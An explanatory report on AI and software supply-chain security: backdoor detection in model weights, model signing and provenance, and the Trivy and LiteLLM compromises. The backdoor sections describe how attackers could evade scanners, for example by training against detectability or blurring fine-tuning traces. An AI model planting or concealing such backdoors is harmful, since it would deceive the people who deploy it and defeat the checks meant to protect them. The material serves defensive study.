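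Asking a student model about its preferences may not reveal everything it has learned from its teacher model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on numbers alone also changed how they represented pictures, moving unrelated images closer to the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 cases. This happened even when the teacher expressed hatred of the trait. For example, students of teachers that expressed hatred of owls never named the owl as their favourite animal, but their internal representations still shifted towards owls.

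### Faults that nobody planted

Most inherited faults probably involve no attacker. If the Qwen model learned an outdated insurance rule from old web pages, the insurer's legal variant will probably repeat it unless the developer's training data corrected it. Other companies' variants of the same model are likely to repeat it too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, says that models also acquire social biases from their training data and can pass them on to the products built with them. It adds that the sources and effects of these biases are poorly understood in practice.

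Fine-tuning can add biases as well as pass them on. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight model, was biased towards a particular answer 17.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 35.8% after. Deeper biases in the fine-tuned model were more likely to match an answer that the original model already preferred, while shallower ones more often came from patterns in the fine-tuning data.

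*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar view of cognitive biases, which are mistakes in reasoning. It also shows that chance can have a large effect. Three training runs of one model, which differed only in their random starting point, scored 0.04, 0.35 and 0.02 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. If the legal model's developer had trained it again from the same files, the insurer might have received a noticeably more or less biased model.

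Contaminated training data can hide an honest fault. If the university's test questions were already on the web when Alibaba trained Qwen, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score would overstate how well it reads a new contract. Comparing several Qwen variants on the same test would not reveal this, because all of them would have inherited the answers. The insurer can avoid the problem by testing with its own contracts, which were never public. A few hundred questions about those contracts would show most of the common honest faults.

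### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Several teams tried in 2026 to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scores every token in the vocabulary directly from the fine-tuned weights, without running the suspect model. This method ranked a token from the real trigger first in all 14 backdoored models, which were based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

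This is a strong result because Khilar fixed the method's rule before building the test cases. But with only 14 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 19%, and the insurer's model is more than 20 times the size of the models tested. Attackers who know the method can also defeat it. Khilar examined eight models trained with a penalty for being detectable. In each one, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but no longer ranked first overall, so a defender would not know which part to rely on.

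Other scanners run the model and watch for signs of a backdoor. One of these, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, lets the model write freely in case it reproduces poisoned text it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger. The paper's own scoring method ranked that sample second, behind the meaningless number 13427, and the sample would not have set off the backdoor. The evidence is limited, since it comes from one backdoor and a paper promoting a rival method, but a trigger that is a style of speech is harder to find this way than a fixed phrase.

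Defenders may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted one could also set off the backdoors it studied, so a search might succeed by finding one of those words instead. But Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors mostly ignored similar-looking triggers. How exact the trigger must be probably depends on how the attacker trained the model, and a careful attacker would include similar-looking triggers among the clean examples so that the model learns to ignore them.

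Finding a backdoor is also easier than removing it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain patterns of internal activity distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those patterns did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing some other patterns did stop it. Unlike the insurer, the researchers could produce triggered prompts to study, because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

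*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a tool that combines several of these approaches by comparing weights, searching for triggers and examining both internal activity and output. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, says it can help people choose which models to investigate first, but he does not claim that it can certify a model as clean or that it will always find the trigger.

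The insurer also has the Qwen model from which the developer made its legal model, so it can compare the two. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in the model's internal activity, which show up in a comparison with the original. The paper suggests this happens because every training example shares the same theme, so the model learns to represent that theme all the time. If so, an attacker could blur the signs by mixing unrelated material into the training data. For the insurer, signs of contract law would be normal, but signs of a particular company's name would be worth investigating. If someone had poisoned Qwen itself, both models would contain the backdoor and the comparison would probably not reveal it.

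## Provenance: what a signed record proves

Examining the legal model's weights can't settle whether they contain a backdoor. The insurer can also ask who made the model, what they made it from, and whether anyone has changed it since. Cryptographic records can establish some of these facts very reliably, but people easily mistake proof of one thing for proof of another.

### Four claims that people run together

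If a model's page has a "verified" mark, an engineer could take it to mean any of four things.

| Claim | Usual name | Best support for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the file | Integrity | A digest from a source the user trusts | The original file was bad |
| This party issued the file | Authenticity | A signature | A thief used the party's account |
| Someone made the file in this way, from these inputs | Provenance | A signed attestation or an independent rebuild | The attestation is false, or the inputs were bad |
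| The file is safe to use | Quality | Tests, scans and reviews | The fault is one that they cannot detect |

An attestation is a signed statement about a component, for example that a certain program built it from certain source code. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that all such statements share the phrase "as attested by identity A". The signature shows only that A made the statement, so the user has to decide whether to trust A.

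A developer can also sign a statement about quality, for example, that the legal model scored 95% on a test of contract questions. The signature would be valid even if the model had scored 60%, but it would give the insurer evidence of who made the false claim.

### Signing a model step by step

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The format works with several kinds of key, and also with Sigstore, a public service for signing software. If the Qwen team used it with Sigstore, the process would go like this:

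1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. A team member logs in to an account, and the program signs the manifest in that account's name.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
5. The insurer downloads the model and the signature file, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest. Its software also checks the signature, the account name and the log entry.

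Most of the time goes on computing digests. The signing library splits large files into pieces of 1 GB, computes the digests of several pieces at once, and then computes a digest of the list:

H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here H is the digest function, C₁ to Cₙ are the pieces, and ‖ means concatenation. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who released the library, timed it on a server with 128 virtual processors. Signing the 30 GB of files for Llama 3.1 8B took 1.5 seconds. Signing the largest model they tried, at 2.3 TB, took 32 minutes, and computing the digests took all but about half a second of that.

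The third step avoids the long-standing problem of stolen signing keys. If a publisher keeps one private key for years, a thief who gets it can sign anything in the publisher's name. With Sigstore, the program creates a new pair of keys each time it signs. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate, typically valid for only ten minutes, that links the public key to the account. The program then signs the manifest and discards the private key, so a later intruder can't steal it.

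The certificate has expired by the time the insurer checks the signature, but the log entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. Anyone can read the log, and Sigstore can only add to it. Software pairs up the digests of the entries, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until a single digest remains, called the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, Sigstore supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and the insurer's software uses these to recompute the root. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 digests, or less than a kilobyte. Altering an old entry would change the root, and people who monitor the log would notice.

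If someone on the Qwen team monitors the log, they can notice a signature in the team's name that the team did not make. The log doesn't prevent such false signatures.

In the last step, the insurer has to specify which account it expects the signature to come from. Anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature from their own account, so the attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it as Open-OSS. Software that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted it.

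### A weight file swapped after signing

Suppose the Qwen team signs a model, and an attacker then steals a team member's Hugging Face login and replaces one of the weight files with another of the same name and size. When the insurer downloads the model, the new file's digest does not match the one in the manifest, so the software does not load the model. The attacker could put the new digest in the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match the manifest.

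To make a new signature, the attacker would need the team's signing account. A stolen Hugging Face login would not be enough unless the team used the same account for both. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that registries could let publishers sign with their registry login. That would make signing almost effortless, but it would also let anyone who stole the login sign the replacement file, and the team would then rely mainly on the public log to find out.

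CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model, which is true only for users who insist on a valid signature from the right account. A distributor could remove the signature and hope that other users load the model anyway. It could also supply an older version with a known flaw, since the old signature would still be valid. To prevent that, the insurer has to specify the version as well as the signer.

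The signature also protects only the files listed in the manifest. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only the weights and treat templates and configuration files as editable. An attacker could then edit the chat template without changing the weights, as Mir2k did with the two models that told users to run a command. Signing the whole folder closes this gap, provided the insurer's software also rejects any file not listed in the manifest.

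### A backdoor planted before signing

Suppose an attacker poisons the legal texts that the pseudonymous developer uses for fine-tuning. The developer trains the model, notices nothing and signs it. The digests match, the signature is valid, the account is the right one and the log contains the entry. All five steps succeed and establish that the insurer has received exactly the weights the developer published, but they don't reveal that those weights contain a backdoor.

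The same thing has happened with ordinary software. In *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, Pearcy (2025) cites the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, in which backdoored code went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature. He concludes that companies need to scan models as well as check signatures. His employer, HiddenLayer, has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a model scanner. The conclusion is still sound, although no scanner reliably finds backdoors in weights.

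*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured a similar effect among AI agents. One agent extracted a list of requirements from a document, signed it and passed it to other agents to carry out. When the researchers tampered with the list in transit, the signature prevented every unsafe result. But when they inserted a bad line before the first agent signed the list, the rate of unsafe results rose from 11.1% to 63.9% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the list was corrupt in all 23 unsafe cases. The percentages don't carry over to model files, since the agents were signing task instructions, but the cause is the same: the signature protected whatever the first agent had extracted.

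A fault can also enter a model during training. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between. Even the first signature is made too late to reveal what happened during training.

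### Is signing worth the trouble?

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model registries should adopt signing now. They say that attackers have already targeted registry users with malware and with models that impersonate well-known organisations, and that other kinds of attack are possible. Researchers had found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers upload malicious models under other people's names, and some maintainers could change hundreds of models. Most research had focused on poisoned training data, and few people were working on the simpler problem of making sure that users received the model its publisher intended.

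*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* also discusses the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too fast to build on, and that any real solution would cost too much. Its timings answer the objection about cost well, and its proposal puts the work on registries so that individual frameworks needn't change. Whether other problems are more urgent is harder to settle. Signing would have stopped few of the attacks on models described so far. The fake Privacy Filter and JFrog's 13 repositories, for example, contained exactly what their publishers meant to upload. In the slides for their talk, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues claim only that signing gives "a basic notion of integrity".

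CoSAI treats this basic protection as the first of three levels:

- **Level 1:** The producer signs the model as a single object, which links its contents to the producer's identity.
- **Level 2:** Each signature also refers to the components that went into the model. The legal model's record would contain the digest of the Qwen model it came from, and Qwen's own signature would cover that digest.
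- **Level 3:** Attestations describe the training process and the model's properties in a form that software can read. The insurer could then automatically reject any model whose record did not name its training data.

The higher levels depend on other people's cooperation. If the pseudonymous developer signs nothing, the chain from Qwen to the insurer has a gap that neither Qwen nor the insurer can fill. If the developer signs, the insurer learns that the same account issued every version, but not whose account it is.

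### Attesting how software was built

Makers of ordinary software can already record provenance. The program that builds a package produces an attestation that lists the digest of the finished file, the source code used, the other inputs and the build service. A common format for these attestations is in-toto, which the OpenSSF specification also uses for its manifest.

An attestation is only as reliable as whoever produces it. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework therefore grades builds by how hard it would be to forge the record. At level 1 a record exists, but the developer could have written anything in it. At level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs the record, so the developer cannot simply edit it afterwards. At level 3 the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key out of reach of the developer's build commands, so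 forging a record requires breaking into the service.

None of these levels covers the quality of the inputs. A level 3 record for Thompson's login program would correctly name the clean source code and the compromised compiler, and a reader would have no reason to suspect either.

Google (2023) proposed extending SLSA and Sigstore to models, treating training as the build and training data as a dependency. The comparison is useful, but training is much harder to check than compilation.

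### Why training is harder to check

The most convincing check on a build is to repeat it. If an independent party compiles the same source in the same way and gets an identical file, the original builder can't have added anything at that step. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of packages in Debian, a version of Linux, pass continuous tests of this kind. Reaching that level took the project about a decade.

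Repeating a package build usually takes minutes on one computer, but the insurer cannot repeat the training of a language model to check one supplier. By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 500,000 hours on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

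Even someone who could afford to repeat the training would probably get different weights. A developer can record the random numbers that training starts from, but training also adds up many rounded numbers across many processors, and the order of addition can vary between runs. That order affects the rounding. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over many training steps, so the two sets of weights can have different digests even if nobody tampered with either run.

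An outsider usually cannot try at all, because the developer has not released the training data. An attestation can include a digest of that data, but the digest does not reveal what the data contained. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds that current approaches have no efficient way to cryptographically link attestations about training data to the models derived from that data. The paper adds that some models in commercial use have dozens of contributors, and that someone would have to check each contributor's records.

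Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a partial solution to the secrecy problem. The developer arranges digests of all the training documents in a tree, much like the one in Sigstore's log, and publishes the root. Later, the developer can prove whether a particular document was in the set without revealing any of the others. In their tests, building a tree for 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or checking a single entry took tens of microseconds.

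The proof would be useful in a copyright dispute, where the author can supply the document. It is much less useful against poisoning, because the insurer would have to know which poisoned document to ask about. It also covers only exact copies, so an attacker could defeat it by changing one character in each document.

A developer could also publish the root for one dataset and train on another. Preventing that requires proof that the training used the listed data. Cryptographic methods exist for small models, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found none that had worked for large ones. Another option is hardware that signs a record of which program ran on which data. The insurer would then have to trust the hardware's maker, which is probably easier than trusting a pseudonymous developer.

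Training records can still help after something goes wrong. If the university finds that someone has poisoned its dataset, anyone whose records list it can look up which models they trained on it.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials collects this information for a whole product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and now also cover AI. CycloneDX has a variant called ML-BOM for machine-learning components, and SPDX 3 has separate parts for models and datasets. The insurer's list would include PyTorch, the 200 packages, both downloaded models with their versions, the university's dataset and the hosted model. If attackers compromised one of the packages, the engineers could search the list instead of checking every server.

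However, the list contains only what its author put in it. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that both formats record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. If the developer wrote that the legal model came from Qwen, the insurer's list would repeat the claim. Signing the list would prove only who had compiled it.

Some of the omissions are technical. Developers often compress a model using calibration data to identify which weights matter most. None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires a record linking this data to the compressed file. Other omissions occur because suppliers do not disclose their training data, leaving that part of the list blank or vague. The hosted model's entry can also go out of date within hours.

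Nguyen and colleagues think AI bills of materials are at an early stage in recording security information. They suggest pairing these bills with machine-readable records of known faults in models, like those for software packages, so that a warning about one model could reach users of its fine-tuned variants.

### Checking lineage from the weights

Hugging Face lets publishers tag the model from which they made their own, but the tag is self-reported. Publishers had named a parent for only 22.2% of the 16,977 models that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Working out a model's lineage from its file would be better, and in some cases the insurer can do this.

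Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. If w is the list of Qwen's weights and w′ the legal model's, the relative distance ‖w′ − w‖ ÷ ‖w‖ should be small. For two unrelated models of the same design, whose weights are about equally large and uncorrelated, it would be close to √2, or about 1.41. LoRA makes the comparison even easier because developers often apply it to only some of a model's tables and leave the rest identical to the parent's. The insurer could therefore confirm fairly easily that the legal model came from Qwen.

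A publisher could try to hide a model's origin by reordering the neurons within its layers, which moves the weights but leaves the output practically unchanged. An investigator would then have to match up the neurons before comparing the weights. The comparison also cannot show which of two related models came first, or what data the developer used. It does not work for distillation, because a student model need not share any weights with its teacher.

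Exact proof is possible when the new model comes from a repeatable conversion instead of more training. This matters because many people who run models on their own machines use quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. At about five bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model shrinks from 16 GB to 5 GB. The company that trained the model signs the original, but somebody else usually makes the quantized copy. That person can sign the copy too, but the signature doesn't prove that the copy is faithful to the original.

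Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model files. They looked for everything an outsider would need to repeat the quantization and get an identical file. None of the 198 recorded all of it, although for 148 of them the original weights and any calibration data were available in principle. GGUF has no field for one of the required items, the details of how the quantization program was compiled, which makes this result less surprising. Only 19 of the repositories' descriptions gave the program's version.

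They then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they recreated one. When they added a compiler setting and the exact level of compression for each table of weights, they recreated seven of the eight on a standard PC processor. The remaining file came from an older version of the program and matched none of the six setups they tried. The same publisher owned all four repositories and documents his work unusually well, so other people's files may be harder to recreate.

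The compiler setting matters because some processors calculate a × b + c in one step and others in two, with different rounding. That can change which compressed value the program assigns to a weight. In the one model Liu and Tsai tested, the effect on quality was negligible, but the files differed, so a user who found a mismatch could not tell a legitimate difference from tampering. They tried to separate the two statistically, but random changes to up to 0.2% of the weights could pass for legitimate variation, and a targeted change to the table that represents tokens escaped detection. The reliable solution is to fix the setting, record it and require an exact match.

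An exact match proves that the copy was made from the original by the stated method. If the original contained a backdoor, the copy may contain it too, and the check would still succeed.

### How many people sign and check

Nobody seems to have published a current count of signed models on Hugging Face. The site has long let publishers sign their changes with their own keys, but studies from 2023 and 2024, cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues, found that fewer than 2% of models used this option. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded software changes. Signing appears to be much less common for models, although changes and models are different units and people who sign tend to be more careful than average.

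Adoption is higher where a registry does the signing itself. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Google was testing the same format on Kaggle, its model and dataset site, in July 2025. A registry can also require signatures, as Maven Central does for Java packages. PyPI made an older type of signature optional and eventually removed it because few people used it and many signatures could not be verified.

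Signatures have no effect unless somebody checks them, and checking seems to be even rarer than signing. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gave coding assistants software packages to install and recorded whether they looked at the published signatures, attestations or bills of materials. The assistants opened at least one of these records in 16 of 2,114 trials and verified none. A more expensive model did not help; the most capable one opened nothing in 50 trials. The paper recommends building the check into the software around the model, so that it runs on every installation regardless of what the model does.

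*Nothing Breaks* (2026) looked at work that coding agents had done in real projects. Of 9,659 changes to files that automate testing and releases, 23 mentioned a tool for verifying signatures. None of these removed or weakened a check, and seven added one. Agents therefore don't seem to be removing verification, but most of the projects had little of it to begin with.

### Flagged models in use

Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models publicly flagged in a database run by Protect AI. In October 2026, they reported finding 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories.

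An automatic scanner flagged these models, so they are not necessarily malicious. Hugging Face published the most referenced one for its own tests. A reference in code also doesn't prove that anyone loads the model, so the figures count projects that might be exposed, whether or not they have been harmed.

To see how developers use the models, the researchers traced where each model's name went in 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories and looked for recurring patterns. In some patterns, the name went straight to a loading function. In others, it passed through variables or other functions first, or loading depended on practical conditions, such as whether the file was already on the disk. None of the patterns included a check of the model's signature, digest or origin.

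This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but it doesn't show that nobody makes them. The method finds recurring patterns, so it could miss a check that only a few projects perform. It would also miss checks made outside the Python code, such as a company verifying models before adding them to its internal mirror. The sample also includes only projects that refer to flagged models, and the developers of those projects may be less careful than others.

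The paper also reports 533 places where programs loaded flagged pickle files unsafely. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or switched off an available protection. That count probably overstates the danger slightly, because it includes programs that don't mention PyTorch's restricted loader, which newer versions of PyTorch use by default. In 48 other places, the developer had explicitly turned on trust_remote_code.

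Nguyen and colleagues found that many frameworks download models through the same few functions in Hugging Face's library. They recommend that these functions warn users, or ask for approval, before downloading a flagged model. Hugging Face could add signature checks to the same functions, which would protect developers who never thought to write their own.

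## Pinning: fixing the exact version

A signature shows who approved a file, but the insurer's software often requests a file without specifying its version. Suppose the assistant reaches the hosted model through LiteLLM, the Python package mentioned earlier. If the engineers ask only for "litellm", the installer fetches whichever version is newest. Engineers call this floating. With a pin, the installer accepts only one exact version, and a new release reaches the assistant only after somebody at the insurer changes the request.

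### Versions, tags and digests

Some pins are less exact than they look.

| What the engineers request | Example | Who could still change what they get |
|---|---|---|
| A range of versions | LiteLLM 1.80 or later | Anyone able to publish a LiteLLM release |
| A name and version | LiteLLM 1.82.6 | Anyone able to add a file to that release, and the registry's operator |
| A tag | Version 0.34.2 of a tool on GitHub | Anyone able to move the tag |
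| A digest or commit | The file with one particular digest | Nobody, unless they can break the digest function |

PyPI does not let a publisher replace a file, but a release usually has several files: the source code and compiled copies for different processors and Python versions. The installer picks the one that suits the machine. A package released in 2023 may have no compiled copy for Python 3.14, and until July 2026 someone with a stolen publishing token could have added one. Python 3.14 users who had pinned that release by name and version could then have received the attacker's file, while everyone else still got the original files.

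A tag is a name that points to a commit, a saved state of a project's files in the version-control system git. GitHub and Hugging Face both store projects in git. Anyone with the right access can point a tag at a different commit, and every later download by that tag will get the new files. Maintainers sometimes do this for good reasons, such as keeping "v1" on the newest release in the first series.

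Nobody can redirect a commit's identifier to changed files, because git computes it as a digest of the files, the author, the message and the previous commit's identifier. Pinning a Python package by digest gives the same protection, since the installer computes the digest of the file it downloads and stops if it doesn't match the pinned one.

### Lock files

If the engineers pin only the 25 packages they chose, the installer still picks versions of the other 175. A lock file pins all 200. A tool works out the complete set of dependencies once and records the exact version and digest of each in the file. Later installations use the file, so the engineers get the same versions whether they build the assistant on Monday or Friday.

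Several Python tools can produce lock files, and pip, the standard installer, has an experimental command for this. When Willison tried the command on two packages, it wrote a 519-line file. The older and better-known pip freeze command records only names and versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the output of pip freeze is not a lock file, because a secure lock file must include digests.

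A lock file can pin a bad version as well as a good one. If an engineer generated one while a malicious release was online, it would record that release and its digest. Once the registry removed the release, installation would fail and somebody would investigate. But if the insurer's internal mirror had saved a copy, every build would keep installing the malware and passing the digest check.

### Pinning a model

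Hugging Face's libraries accept a `revision` argument when loading a model, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit. Without it, the library uses the main branch, where publishers normally put their newest files. Whoever controls the repository can move a tag, but a full commit identifier fixes the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template together. This includes weights of many gigabytes, because the commit contains a digest of each large file, even though the site stores the files themselves elsewhere.

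A pinned repository can still refer to one that is not pinned. Some models use custom code from a separate repository, and Transformers has a second argument, code_revision, for pinning it. Fine-tuned models can have the same problem. If the pseudonymous developer had published the legal model only as a LoRA addition, its configuration file would name the Qwen model it modifies, and the engineers would have to pin both.

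### Trivy's tags

An attack in March 2026 tested several of these kinds of pin at once. It involved Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically on GitHub whenever they prepare a release, using a ready-made component called trivy-action. According to *20 Days Later* (2026), an early analysis by the security company BoostSecurity, over 10,000 automated workflows on GitHub refer to trivy-action. These workflows often have access to a project's publishing passwords.

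In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation and stole a privileged access token. The maintainers disclosed this on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but the attackers kept their access. Wiz's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, explains that the maintainers did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time, so the attackers could have used one that still worked to steal the new ones. BoostSecurity thought it more likely that nobody had replaced the original token.

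At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers moved trivy-action's version tags to malicious commits. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives the number moved as 76 of 77 in its timeline but 75 in its description of the method, while BoostSecurity gives 75 of 76. In all these accounts, 0.35.0 was the only version whose tag was not moved. The attackers also moved all seven tags of setup-trivy, a smaller component that installs the scanner, and published a malicious release of Trivy itself.

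For each tag, the attackers took the newest genuine code and replaced one file. They copied the author's name, the dates and the message from the commit the tag had previously pointed to. The first half of the 204-line replacement file stole passwords and keys, and the second half ran the real scan, so the workflow finished normally with the usual results. A project that had requested version 0.34.2 for months was still requesting it, and nothing in the project's own files had changed.

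GitHub can make a published release unchangeable, and Aqua Security credits this feature with saving 0.35.0. But its post gives another reason: that tag already pointed to the code the attackers started from, so moving it might have drawn attention. GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags. Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have moved the tags first and then locked them, and it advises users to rely only on full commit identifiers.

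### Commit pins that failed

The malicious tags of trivy-action stayed up for about 12 hours. Workflows that had pinned trivy-action to a genuine commit made after 9 April 2025 were safe, but some pinned to an older commit were not. Trivy-action fetches setup-trivy when it runs, and until that date it did so by tag. A workflow with an older pin ran the trivy-action code it had pinned, but that code fetched a malicious setup-trivy if it ran during the roughly four hours when setup-trivy's tags were malicious.

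These users had followed the standard advice, but their pin fixed the instruction to fetch setup-trivy, not what setup-trivy contained. A commit pin protects a chain of components only if each one pins the next, and the only way to check that is to read the code at the pinned commit. For Python packages, a lock file avoids the problem by listing every component in one place.

The attackers also used a commit pin. To build the malicious Trivy release, they changed the project's release instructions to fetch a common GitHub tool by its full commit identifier. The identifier belonged to a forged commit, under a well-known engineer's name, that downloaded malicious source code from a look-alike domain. BoostSecurity notes that the change looked like good security practice. It advises pinning by commit, but only after checking that the commit is legitimate.

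### LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy to scan their code before each release. Malware then stole a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) attributes the theft to a "mutable reference" to trivy-action, meaning one whose target could change.

The attackers used other stolen credentials first. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes a program that spread through npm from 20 March. It stole publishing tokens, identified which packages each token could publish and released infected versions of them. On 23 March the attackers compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

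On 24 March, attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI and, soon after, 1.82.8. Both contained a program that collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. In 1.82.7, the program ran when an application loaded one part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the program could steal secrets from a machine even if nobody ever used LiteLLM on it.

According to PyPI, the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked downloads 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then, the malicious versions had been downloaded over 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version.

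Other figures are lower. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, and Daniel Hnyk, whose analysis Willison cites, found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Nobody seems to have reconciled these figures with PyPI's. Hnyk's figures would put the unpinned share even higher, at about 60%. Either way, the number of affected organisations must be much smaller than the number of downloads, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

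Projects that had pinned version 1.82.6 or earlier did not get the malware. Neither did users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, because the maintainers had pinned the image's dependencies. Pinning by name and version was enough in this case because the attackers had published new version numbers instead of altering old ones.

Some people received LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. Hnyk found 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases. If the insurer had pinned one of those packages but not LiteLLM, a build during the attack could have installed the malware.

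LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release system after this, and attackers broke into the new one. LiteLLM reports that on 21 October 2026 its own system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Users could not rely on a signature check to reject it, because the attackers had used the signing system in the attack, but pinning to any earlier version kept it out.

### Old releases on PyPI

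The LiteLLM attack also led PyPI to act on an old weakness that let publishers add files to years-old releases. Its staff had discussed the problem in January 2024, but some projects used the feature to support new versions of Python, and the discussion stalled. It resumed in March 2026, and on 8 July PyPI adopted a rule that rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old.

Before deciding, PyPI's staff checked how many projects the rule would affect. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. The staff know of no attack that used the weakness, and think this was only because attackers had not noticed it.

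PyPI's rule against adding files to a release after two weeks makes pinning by name and version considerably safer, but an attacker can still add files before then. PyPI also tells users not to depend on the rule yet, because their software cannot confirm that a release is closed. A participant in the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?* pointed out that PyPI can always change or remove the rule. A lock file with digests would reject an added file regardless of PyPI's policy.

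### Pinning only the packages you chose

Security guides commonly recommend pinning, but many developers pin only the packages they name themselves. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested the effect of this practice on npm, using a sample of 10,000 popular packages and 10,000 GitHub projects. The typical GitHub project named 11 packages, which brought in another 150.

The researchers took each project's dependency list from September 2022 and made a second version with every direct dependency pinned. They then used an npm option to ignore anything published after a chosen date, and worked out what each list would have installed at five points over the next 12 months. They updated neither list during the simulation, so the results show the effect of pinning when developers then leave the list alone.

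| Average per project | Original list | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links between packages that accept new versions automatically | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

The first row shows the study's measure of exposure to malicious updates. Pinning reduced it by about 1%, while dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose by about 27%. Most of the links belonged to transitive dependencies, which the pins did not affect.

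The average hides a difference between small and large projects. If F is the number of floating links and N the number of packages in the project, the study's statistical model estimates that pinning changes ln(F + 1) by

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(N).

This is about 17% fewer floating links for a project with 50 packages, and about 13% more for one with 2,000. According to the paper, the two effects balance at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had 498 or more. The rounded coefficients above give a balance point of about 482.

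Pinning can increase the number of floating links because npm may install extra copies of a package when version requirements conflict. Suppose a project uses package C directly and also uses package A, which needs version 8.4 of C or a later version 8 release. If the project accepts any version 8 of C, npm can install one copy that suits both. If the project pins C at 8.3, npm installs that version for the project and a newer one for A. Each copy may bring its own dependencies, most of which float. In a large project with many such conflicts, the extra packages can add more floating links than pinning removed.

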